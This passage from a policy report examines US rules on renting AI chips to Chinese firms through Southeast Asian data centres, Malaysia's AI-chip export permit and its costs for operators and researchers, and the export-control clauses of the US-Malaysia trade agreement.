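Summaries of the rule differ on whether BIS also adds together the computing power rented to separate customers. The National Law Review (2026) describes access by "a company", while A&O Shearman and WilmerHale write "companies". An operator that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would be wise to assume that BIS counts all 800 chips together, for a total processing performance of about 12.7 million.

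The section also covers computing power that a data centre provides "for" a restricted-country company through someone else. For example, a Johor operator might rent 500 H100s to a company in Shenzhen and 300 to a Singapore start-up that trains a model for a bank in Shanghai. If BIS counts both customers, the total is 800 H100s and the operator's next order of servers needs a licence. Holland & Knight notes that the control applies when the exporter has reason to know about such an arrangement, so suppliers now have to ask about their customers' customers.

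**Later changes of use.** A data centre in Osaka might buy 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and rent 1,000 of them to a Shenzhen company two years later. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer that needs its approval, although nobody has moved or sold a server. Whoever has the hardware at that point must get the approval, even if they took no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell their buyers about this requirement in advance, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

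A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. This presumption gives the rule much of its force, because BIS can't easily question a data centre operator in Johor, but Nvidia or Dell can refuse to deliver until the operator answers.

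**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed if the restricted-country company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's preamble contradicts this exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

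The exemption could be very large. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Much of such a company's work is recommending videos, but the same GPUs can also train a chatbot, and a supplier's report to BIS will not show whether the company has switched from one to the other.

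**Existing arrangements.** A data centre that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted-country companies has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS confirmed the deadline, 17 February 2027, in guidance on 1 December. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP.

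The legal basis for this deadline is weak. If the chips arrived last year and the customer has not changed, nobody is exporting, re-exporting or transferring anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS can still threaten to restrict future exports to the data centre, which is likely to persuade an operator that wants next year's chips to comply.

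WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that the existing statute did not give BIS enough authority.

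### The older control on shipments for Chinese companies

Supplying a data centre below 12 million TPP may still require a licence under section 744.23, which controls shipments "for" a restricted-country company. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS interprets this to include shipments for a data centre where such a company rents more than half the computing power. A small site that rents all of its 400 H100s to one Shenzhen firm has an aggregate TPP of only 6.3 million, but on this reading its supplier needed a licence. BIS says the section has always meant this and advises companies that have breached it to report themselves.

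Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times. That keeps any one Chinese customer below the 50% test, but it does not keep a large site below the new threshold. At a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 49% of the computing power is about 78 million TPP.

### What a host country could add

A host government could regulate renting under its own law, without extending its export permit to chips that never leave the country. The simplest measure would require anyone who rents out AI chips to identify each customer, its ultimate parent and the amount of computing power it uses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks of this kind, ServerNews reports. Malaysia's disclosure plan, as ministers have described it so far, focuses on sites, operators, electricity and GPU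 counts, so a duty to identify cloud customers would go further.

A host country could impose such a duty without banning Chinese customers. It could collect customers' names and so know whom to ask when a foreign government made an allegation. The duty could also cover Chinese-designed accelerators, which may be outside US jurisdiction.

Regular reports from data centre operators would let a national regulator add up what one corporate group rents from several of them. Suppose three subsidiaries of one Shenzhen group each rent 300 H100s from a different Johor data centre. Each operator provides about 4.7 million TPP and does not know about the other two rentals. The regulator would see that one parent's subsidiaries were renting 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP. Section 744.24 might not apply if the sites do not share workloads, but the regulator would know to ask whether they do. The reports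 would need to include small rentals, since a reporting threshold of 758 H100s would miss all three.

A host government could also attach conditions to a data centre's operating licence or investment incentives. Katten advises operators to write contracts that forbid resale to restricted-country companies and let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. The government could make those terms compulsory and require the operator to show that it can disconnect a customer quickly.

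Under a 2024 US programme for preapproved data centres, an operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, and the host country had to give assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The November rule abolished that programme. A host country that now introduces customer checks can use them to support its companies' licence applications, but they don't guarantee easier access.

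### Operators who cannot see the users

Many data-centre companies would have little to report. Natixis found that 84% of data centres in Southeast Asia use colocation, in which the tenants own the servers. The data-centre company knows who signed the lease, how much power the tenant uses and who enters the hall. But it has no account on the servers, so it usually cannot tell whether they are training a language model or ranking videos, or who the work is for.

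A customer-identification law should therefore apply first to the company that controls access to the GPUs, because that company creates the accounts and knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The US rule distinguishes less clearly between that company and its landlord. According to WilmerHale, it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which could include a landlord that has never been able to log in to the machines.

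Even the cloud company may not know who is using its chips, because it may deal only with a reseller. It might rent 2,000 GPUs to a Singapore firm that divides them among eight customers, two of which are shells for the same Chinese developer. The law could require the reseller to report its customers' names, but a dishonest reseller would name the shells and describe their owners as Singaporean. Officials would then need company and payment records to find the real user. Inspecting the customers' computing jobs would be more direct, but it would expose every honest customer's private data, and a developer can encrypt its files or mislabel a training run.

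Stricter checks in Malaysia could also move the business elsewhere. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* expects that middlemen may lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Section 744.24 applies in both countries, though suppliers and officials would have to discover the leases. The section does not apply inside the United States, which analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* call a remaining loophole. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. A Malaysian operator could reasonably object to losing a Chinese customer that can rent the same chips in Virginia.

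### Whether to restrict renting at all

Supporters of restrictions argue that a developer gets the same training capacity from a rented chip as from one it owns. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS likewise treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as a shipment to China. Chinese developers' behaviour supports the argument. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Lin reports that if Moonshot, another Chinese developer, lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year.

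The case for allowing rentals is that a supplier can end them. Once a server is in Shenzhen, the United States has no practical way to get it back, whereas a cloud company can close an account in minutes. Oracle, the US cloud company, cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. A provider can also keep records of who used the chips and when. Chinese companies that rent remain dependent on American-designed chips and have less reason to buy slower domestic ones.

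Supervision is an advantage of renting only if it happens, and there has been little of it in Johor. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, many of them chose Southeast Asia partly to avoid supervision. The case for renting would be considerably stronger if host countries required data centres to identify their customers.

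The value of cutting off a customer also depends on how it uses the chips. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of users needs computing power every day, so losing its rented chips would hurt it immediately. But a company that has finished training a model can download it and run it on chips in China, and closing the company's account afterwards does not get the model back. Renting is therefore much closer to owning when the chips are used for large training runs than when they are used for daily service. Section 744.24 does not distinguish between these uses, apart from its exemption for recommender systems.

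How much a ban would achieve is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's supply for frontier training a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would mean a delay of five or six months. But the model measures computing power, and better chips do not always produce correspondingly better AI. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, yet that leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

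Restrictions may also speed up the move to domestic chips that they are meant to delay. According to Lin, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind US models in the near term, but that using domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable to foreign controls later. Alibaba already plans to train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary.

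BIS could use its case-by-case review to allow some supervised renting. For example, it could license a cluster for daily service on condition that the operator identifies every user, reports large training jobs and disconnects the customer on request. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not state what BIS will consider in reviewing these applications, so a Johor operator preparing for the February deadline cannot know whether offering these terms would help.

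## Costs for data centres and researchers, and ways to reduce them

Chip controls in Southeast Asia create two separate costs, which news reports often merge. Many buyers now need a US licence to get chips, and an owner needs a permit from the host country to send them abroad. MITI confirmed on 13 November 2026 that companies need a permit to export AI chips but not to import them, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). A data centre that runs its servers in Malaysia and scraps them there therefore never needs the export permit.

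Malaysia's permit can't explain Nvidia's decision in November to stop server shipments to four countries. Besides Malaysia, the decision covered Singapore and Thailand, which have no permit aimed at AI chips, and Indonesia, which has no dedicated export control law, according to a researcher interviewed in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

### What an exit permit costs

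An exit permit affects owners who send servers abroad to be repaired, returned, resold or redeployed, and distributors who supply several countries from one warehouse. MITI charges no fee for the permit, but the exporter has to pay a private company, Dagang Net, for access to the online system and obtain a digital signature token issued to a named employee. If the employee loses the token, the company must file a police report before applying for another. MITI advises exporters to drop a deal if a distributor abroad can't supply an end-use statement.

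Waiting for a permit probably costs operators more than the paperwork does. Malaysian customs lets exporters of ordinary goods ship on a provisional declaration and complete the formalities later, but MITI does not allow this for strategic goods. An operator therefore can't ship a broken server on the day it fails and file the forms afterwards.

The permit narrows the resale market. A buyer in Osaka who can get similar servers elsewhere may not want to wait a month for some from Johor. This also affects lenders that accept GPUs as security for a loan, because they need a permit to sell a bankrupt operator's servers abroad. They could avoid the permit by selling the servers within Malaysia, but a Malaysian buyer may now need a US licence.

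A cloud company with sites in Johor and Jakarta faces a similar delay when it wants to move idle servers to the busier site. The permit affects nearly every sale a regional distributor makes, because its whole business is exporting. Some landlords now include the requirement in their contracts. The Port Klang Free Zone offered Speedmatrix land on terms that prohibited chip exports without official approval, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Speedmatrix let the offer expire.

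### No public record of delays or complaints

MITI aims to decide on AI chip exports within five working days, but it does not appear to have published how long these decisions actually take. Its *Client's Charter Performance* (2025) lists targets for other kinds of permit, such as three working days for iron and steel exports, with links to results. It has no entry for strategic trade permits.

No data-centre operator appears to have complained publicly about the chip permit either. Exporters may have found it difficult, since MITI held an online session in August 2025 on "key operational issues" arising from the directive and a workshop in October on its "key operational challenges". MITI did not describe these in the invitations. It also offers companies one-to-one clinics to prevent delays caused by misunderstandings over applications, but it was already offering them in 2024, before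 the chip directive.

Industry reacted favourably in public. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, told the national news agency Bernama that the permit showed the government would not tolerate illicit trading, as Khoo Mohd Sani reported the day after the permit took effect. This reaction is weak evidence about costs, because nobody had had time to use the procedure and the association represents chip companies, which are not the main owners of AI servers.

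The lack of complaints could mean that the permit works smoothly, that few companies have applied, or that companies that depend on MITI's goodwill prefer to complain in private. In November 2026 Malaysia's deputy trade minister promised to ask industry how export controls affect local companies' operations and exports, Malaysiakini reported. Publishing the number of chip permit applications and the median time for each step would largely show whether the permit works smoothly.

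### A failed server and a 30-day wait

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor rents out a server with eight H100s for $2.50 per GPU per hour, with no idle time. The server fails, and the operator has to return it to its maker in California. Each day out of service costs:

8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2.50 = $480

The table counts only the days when the server is in Johor pending approval, because the operator would lose the shipping and repair time even if no permit were required. It assumes that MITI requires notice for every export of a listed chip, as its guideline states, and that the operator files the form on the day of the failure.

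| Approval process | Days of waiting | Lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| Five working days' notice, as Singapore asks for strategic goods | 7 | $3,360 |
| Malaysia's 30-day notice, with the permit issued within that time | 30 | $14,400 |
| MITI replies on day 30 and issues the permit five working days later | 37 | $17,760 |
| MITI replies on day 30 and then requires another 30 days before shipment | 60 | $28,800 |

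At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator saves about $480 in electricity over 30 days while eight GPUs are idle, so the net loss in the second row is roughly $13,900. The operator could also owe a penalty if its contract promises customers a minimum level of service.

For a large operator, this is a minor expense. If it has 1,000 such servers and sends 20 abroad for repair each year, it would lose $288,000 in rent during the 30-day waits, about 0.16% of its $175 million annual revenue. It could avoid much of that loss by keeping two spare servers. A university laboratory with one server would lose all its computing power for a month, or pay about $14,400 to rent the same amount elsewhere.

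The maker could reduce the loss by sending a replacement before it receives the faulty server. The permit would then delay only the return of the faulty server, which is not in use. But sending a replacement to a Malaysian-owned operator is a new shipment of controlled chips to Malaysia, and so is returning a repaired server from California. Either may need a US licence unless an exception applies. If the operator applied only after the repair and BIS took the full 90 days, the lost rent would be $43,200, three times the loss from the Malaysian wait. The operator could shorten the delay by applying while the server was still being repaired.

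### The pause in Nvidia's shipments

On 26 November 2026, a week after the US rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026)). Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers about the halt (CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which republished the full report). Nvidia declined to comment.

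The rule does not require such a stoppage, but Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. A cloud provider executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the licence that data centres with large Chinese customers need by February.

The pause is probably temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was expected to resume shipments after checking its regional partners more closely, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. A person familiar with the matter described a mechanism for releasing the delayed orders but gave no timetable (Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026)). Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to resume, since it booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although this includes some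 sales to Taiwan and China.

American companies may suffer too. Firmus Grid, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, planned two sites in Malaysia to support OpenAI and agreed to rent computing power in Southeast Asia to Meta. It is unclear whether renting Firmus's servers would make OpenAI or Meta the end user under the US exemption. If not, Firmus would need a licence even though its customers are American.

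Banks have reacted faster than governments. CNA reported that some lenders stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project in which Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to serve ByteDance. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had paused new deals and expected the industry to wait three to six months for clarity, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The data-centre company AirTrunk postponed plans to raise $1.5 billion through a property trust in Singapore.

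The US rule may not have caused all of these delays. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that some Malaysian data-centre deals were on hold before BIS announced the rule. The Megaspeed investigation had already given lenders a reason to check who their borrowers' customers were.

### CIMB's worst case

The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated on 19 November that the US restrictions could, in the worst case, lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, The Straits Times reported. In that scenario, data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. For comparison, the government's growth forecast for 2026 ranges from 4.8% to 5.3%.

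The figure may seem low for a country where data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. One likely reason is that much of the money buys imported servers. National accounts count these servers as investment but subtract them as imports, so cancelling an order has little direct effect on GDP, less than cancelling construction work does.

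The outcome could be worse than CIMB's worst case, which the bank published a week before news of Nvidia's pause. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. His figure covers the whole region and includes sites where work has not begun. Lee Ting Han, the Johor state official responsible for investment, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations. CIMB's estimate concerns US restrictions, so it should not be counted as a cost of Malaysia's permit.

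### The advantage of American ownership

The exemption for American-owned buyers gives them an advantage even if BIS approves every application from their competitors. An American cloud company can tell its bank and customers when new servers will arrive, while a Malaysian or Singaporean rival has to wait for a licence. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," Hendrichs said. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because their headquarters are in different countries (The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*).

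Data-centre landlords gain less than cloud companies do. Digital Realty, an American operator, told the newspaper that it might have a "better operating advantage" in Singapore. Equinix, another American operator, noted that it does not directly provide access to computing power. Colocation tenants buy their own servers, and a Singaporean tenant still needs a licence, so these landlords benefit mainly if their tenants are American.

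In Malaysia, the exemption strengthens companies that were already strong. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the country's largest cloud operators are generally Western-dominated. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift further towards American customers and operators without links to China, The Business Times reported. They expect little harm to the Malaysian builders they follow, whose clients include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. So the builders can do well even if Malaysian companies that want to own GPUs lose ground.

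Large and small companies alike need a host permit. Amazon and a local start-up, for example, would both need one to send a server from Johor to Jakarta. Large companies can still meet this requirement more easily because they have compliance staff and spare machines.

### Research users

The US rule affects lawful buyers such as Singtel, Singapore's largest telecommunications company. Its RE:AI service rents out GPUs only within Singapore, mostly to public bodies and research agencies. "No chips are being re-exported," the company told The Business Times. Singtel has installed 4 of RE:AI's planned 6 megawatts of capacity and intends to add the rest from the quarter that starts in January 2027.

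Singtel expects minimal impact and is working with the Singapore government to get the necessary licences. It can keep serving customers with the chips already installed, so the risk is to the expansion. At 700 watts per chip, 2 megawatts could power at most about 2,850 H100s, before counting cooling and other equipment. If a third of a national research service's capacity were delayed by several months, users could face longer queues, but the service would not shut down.

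Universities and small research groups have been largely absent from the public debate. None in the five countries appears to have published an account of the US rule delaying an order or Malaysia's permit holding up a server. The closest evidence is from Hendrichs, who lists research institutes among the buyers likely to be affected because they want to own their chips. He expects less trouble for groups that rent from American cloud companies.

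| How a research group gets computing power | US licence for new chips | Host permit to send a failed server abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Buys its own H100 server in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Rents from an American cloud company in Malaysia | No, but a monthly report | Yes; the cloud company applies |
| Rents from Singtel in Singapore | Yes; Singtel applies | None aimed at AI chips |

Renting cannot always replace buying. A hospital research group may have to keep patient records on machines that it or its government controls, and a laboratory that studies hardware needs physical access to it. Renting can also cost more than buying for a group that uses GPUs every day for several years.

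Small research groups may need a Malaysian permit without realising it. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that many laboratories use because it is cheap, has a TPP of about 5,300. Malaysia's exception for chips not meant for data centres ends at a TPP of 4,800, so the card is on the controlled list. Under MITI's broad reading, a student who takes one from Malaysia to a conference in Bangkok would need a single-use permit. For strategic goods carried by hand, MITI asks for the traveller's passport and itinerary as well as the usual documents.

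A public institution might not need the permit, because Malaysian regulations exempt acts done on behalf of the government. A company claiming this exemption needs a letter of appointment from the relevant agency. The exemption could help a national laboratory working for a ministry, but probably not a professor at a private university who needs a card repaired.

### Permits for several shipments and trusted companies

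A permit that covers many shipments removes most of the waiting. MITI lets companies reuse a bulk or multiple-use permit, but not a single-use one, for returns and repairs ("reverse logistics"), provided they stay within the approved quantity. A large data-centre operator could therefore get one permit at the start of the year for the faulty servers it expects to send to its suppliers.

Singapore has a similar system for strategic goods. According to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Trade Scheme Bulk Permit*, a company with a bulk permit can apply for customs clearance just before it hands over the cargo, instead of five working days ahead. Singapore designed the permit for companies with many transactions or short lead times. If Singapore adds AI chips to its control list, it can use this procedure for them from the first day.

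The risk of bulk and multiple-use permits is that officials see less of each shipment. In Malaysia, holders of these permits keep proof of delivery on file and submit it only on request (MITI). According to MITI's FAQ, there is no system for tracking the quantities exported under a permit, although the customs computer rejects a shipment that exceeds the approved amount. If the computer checks each declaration separately, a company with a permit for 100 servers could send 100 twice. Requiring exporters to submit serial numbers on the day each shipment leaves would close that gap without making them wait.

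Trusted status can also outlast the reasons for granting it. A smuggler might buy a company with a good record or recruit its export manager. Singapore Customs' *Bulk Permit* requires holders to report changes to their structure, internal processes or compliance staff within 14 days. This is sensible, but a dishonest owner may not report them. A good commercial reputation is no substitute for checks. Diario TI describes Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, as an Nvidia partner. Unannounced visits to a few trusted companies each year would give them a reason to remain honest.

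Small institutions may never qualify, because a compliance programme is a lot of work for a department that exports one broken server every two years. A national research network could run one programme for all its member universities, but it would need to check its members, since one careless laboratory could make the others lose their status.

### Faster repairs and deadlines

Servers sent back to their manufacturer for repair should get a faster procedure because officials know their intended destination. MITI could publish a list of repair centres run by server makers in countries with reliable export controls. To use one, an owner would submit the serial numbers, the maker's fault report and the maker's agreement to accept the server. MITI would answer within two working days, and the owner would later file proof that the server had arrived.

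A smuggler could describe working servers as faulty. The fault report makes this harder, because the maker's engineers would have to collude or fail to notice that a customer was returning 200 working servers. Someone could also redirect a crate after it left Malaysia. MITI would notice if the maker did not confirm delivery, but by then the servers might be in China. MITI could limit the loss by capping how many servers each owner may have in transit at once. Independent repair shops should stay outside the fast procedure, at least at first, because a smuggler can easily set one up.

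MITI may not be able to introduce this by changing its guideline, because the Strategic Trade Act sets the 30-day notice for unlisted goods. For listed goods, the 30 days is only an administrative request from MITI. Moving AI chips to the Strategic Items List would therefore make it easier to speed up harmless shipments, which could help exporters. It would also remove the weapons condition, which could help prosecutors.

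For other exports, a deadline for MITI's first reply would help most. Sending late cases to a senior official would be safer than having Parliament make their approval automatic, which would invite smugglers to file many complicated applications just before a long holiday. Officials might also refuse difficult applications to avoid missing the deadline, so MITI should publish its refusals as well as its processing times. Singapore's system leaves some room for judgement. Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* states that officials process most complete applications within five working days, but that applications can take longer depending on the product, destination and parties.

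Honest exporters also need a way to correct mistakes. According to MITI's FAQ, the Act has no provision for voluntary disclosure, and an exporter can't amend a wrong customs declaration after the goods have left. A university that discovers it sent a server abroad without a permit has little to gain by reporting itself. Malaysia could offer a lower penalty to exporters who report themselves before an investigation begins. To prevent abuse, it could limit the offer to exporters who can show where the chips are.

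### Exemptions for small quantities

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a licence exception for small buyers, called Low Processing Performance. Its yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP would have covered 212 eight-GPU H100 servers, more than most universities would ever have bought. The November 2026 rule, as law firms have described it, has no comparable exception for the five countries. A laboratory in Penang that wants one eight-GPU server may therefore need a licence today, although it would not have needed one under the AI Diffusion Rule, which critics considered too strict.

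The old limit would be far too high if BIS restored it for these countries, because a smuggler could register several companies and buy up to the limit through each. The table shows how many companies it would take to obtain 50,000 H100s in a year, roughly the size of the gap in Megaspeed's GPU count.

| Yearly limit per buyer | H100s per buyer | Companies needed for 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9 million TPP | 1,699 | 30 |
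| 1 million TPP | 63 | 794 |
| 130,000 TPP | 8 | 6,250 |

A limit of 1 million TPP would still cover seven eight-GPU servers, which is plenty for many research groups. Setting up 794 convincing front companies would be difficult, especially if suppliers had to report every sale under the exception and BIS compared the buyers' owners and addresses. BIS could reduce the risk further by limiting the exception to recognised universities and public research institutes, but this would exclude start-ups with the same modest needs.

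An exemption from an exit permit would have to be smaller still, because the chips would already be on their way out of the country. Even an exemption for eight H100s a year could attract smugglers. At $25,000 each and a resale margin of 50%, the chips would earn each company $100,000 in profit, much more than it costs to register a company. Malaysia could instead exempt an owner's first few repairs each year if the chips go to the manufacturer and the owner registers their serial numbers before they leave. The student with the gaming card would need a separate exemption for a single card carried by hand and brought back within a few weeks.

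## Sovereignty, trade law and relations with China

A permit causes delays for exporters and creates a political risk for the host government. Malaysia is non-aligned, meaning it avoids taking sides between the United States and China. Its permit mainly serves US policy by helping to keep American-designed chips out of China, which is Malaysia's largest trading partner. Malaysiakini reported that trade between Malaysia and China was worth RM541.9 billion in 2025. Malaysia can't easily offend Washington either, since it exported about RM233 billion of goods to the United States that year, according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026).

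The permit's history makes it look like a US initiative. In March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia introduced the permit in July, a week after President Trump announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, though the timing does not prove that the tariff caused the permit. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* concluded that the permit effectively made Malaysia an extension of US export controls.

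### How Malaysia describes its position

Malaysia has traditionally recognised only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail repeated this position to visiting US Treasury officials in May 2024. On this view, Malaysia has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls.

Malaysian ministers' statements in November 2026 were harder to reconcile. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, promised an "independent review in accordance with Malaysian law" of suspected re-exports. But his superior, Johari Abdul Ghani, had told a regional forum in Shenzhen that Malaysian data centres must follow US rules if they want advanced American chips. The Straits Times reported that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply" when discussing the new US restrictions.

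These statements are consistent if companies, not the state, have the duty to follow US rules. A company that buys American chips accepts American conditions, while Malaysian officials enforce only the Strategic Trade Act. Singapore makes the same distinction between the duties of companies and those of the state.

In practice, Malaysia has blurred the distinction between applying its own export controls and enforcing those of the US. The chip directive asks exporters for a US re-export licence, so if the US refuses the licence, Malaysia may refuse the permit. The government's promise to tell data centres not to serve companies on the US Entity List is even closer to enforcing a US measure.

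### The text of Articles 5.1 and 5.2

The question became more urgent when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States offered a 19% tariff on Malaysian goods, with exemptions for 1,711 product lines. In return, Malaysia made commitments on trade, investment and security. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) reproduces these commitments in full.

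Article 5.1 concerns imports, so it has little direct bearing on chips leaving Malaysia. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia "shall" adopt a measure with equivalent restrictive effect or agree on a timetable for one. The measure must address a "shared economic or national security concern". In Parliament, the opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal asked whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China if the United States did.

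MITI replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Malaysia has to act only on shared concerns, after discussions with Washington. The word "shared" in the article supports this reading, but the article does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared, and it requires agreement only on the timetable.

Article 5.2, the important one for chips, commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" those controls, which would rule out supplying goods that American companies are not allowed to supply.

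Critics read this as a duty to follow US policy, and the wording strongly supports that reading. The word "all" would include controls aimed at Russia and Iran as well as those on chips for China. "In force" could mean in force at signing or at any later time. Under the second interpretation, Malaysia would have to align with the November 2026 rule, including its limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

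MITI responds that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation and that Malaysian law governs how the country carries it out. The ministry does not mention the word "align". The phrase "through its domestic regulatory process" supports its position, because it means that US rules would not become Malaysian law unless Parliament or a ministry acted. However, the phrase describes how Malaysia must align and does not clearly allow it to refuse.

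The next paragraph calls only for cooperation "with a view to" restricting dealings with companies on US sanctions lists, consistent with domestic law. The drafters evidently knew how to write a softer commitment, which makes the ministry's reading of the first paragraph harder to accept.

The agreement creates no court to settle the question. Under Article 7.4, a government that believes the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". The United States could therefore raise tariffs based on its own reading of the agreement. Malaysia's benefit from cooperating is less certain, because the United States "may" take that cooperation into account when it administers export controls.

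Article 2.1 could hinder enforcement, because it forbids Malaysia from using import licensing in a way that restricts American goods. A register based on compulsory declarations should be compatible with this rule, but a permit that let officials turn away American chips might not be.

### An agreement that is not in force

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange notices confirming that their legal procedures are complete, unless they choose another date. They had not exchanged these notices by late November 2026, and VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* described the agreement as still unratified, so Article 5.2 does not currently bind Malaysia.

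MPs on both sides of Parliament opposed ratifying the US-Malaysia trade deal. In January 2026, five opposition MPs sued Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and the government, arguing that he lacked the constitutional authority to bind the federation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *5 PN MPs seek Federal Court reference on US-Malaysia trade deal* (2026). The government applied in June to strike out the suit, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). Malay Mail's *Four Pakatan MPs urge Putrajaya to halt ART ratification* (2026) reported that four MPs from Anwar's coalition also called for a halt to ratification.

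The four were responding to a US Supreme Court ruling of 20 February that the president had no power to impose the tariffs behind the deal. In March Johari called the agreement "null and void". This was a political judgement, since there were no reports that Malaysia had sent a notice of termination, and The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) noted that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington. By July Johari was promising to consult MPs before a decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)).

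The unratified agreement still gives the United States leverage over Malaysia. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. The rate could reach 25% if the United States is dissatisfied with the continuing talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. In response, Johari insisted on the agreement's 19% ceiling. He will find it difficult to claim that ceiling while maintaining that the agreement's commitments on export controls are dead. The United States expects to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

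### Similar clauses in other agreements

Other Southeast Asian governments have negotiated different wording:

| Country | Commitment on export controls | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Align with all unilateral US controls in force | Signed October 2025, not ratified |
| Cambodia | Align with relevant US controls case by case, when the United States asks | Signed October 2025 |
| Indonesia | Align with US controls and restrict unauthorised re-exports | Signed February 2026 |
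| Thailand | Cooperate on export controls, under a 2025 framework | Key terms agreed November 2026, text not final |

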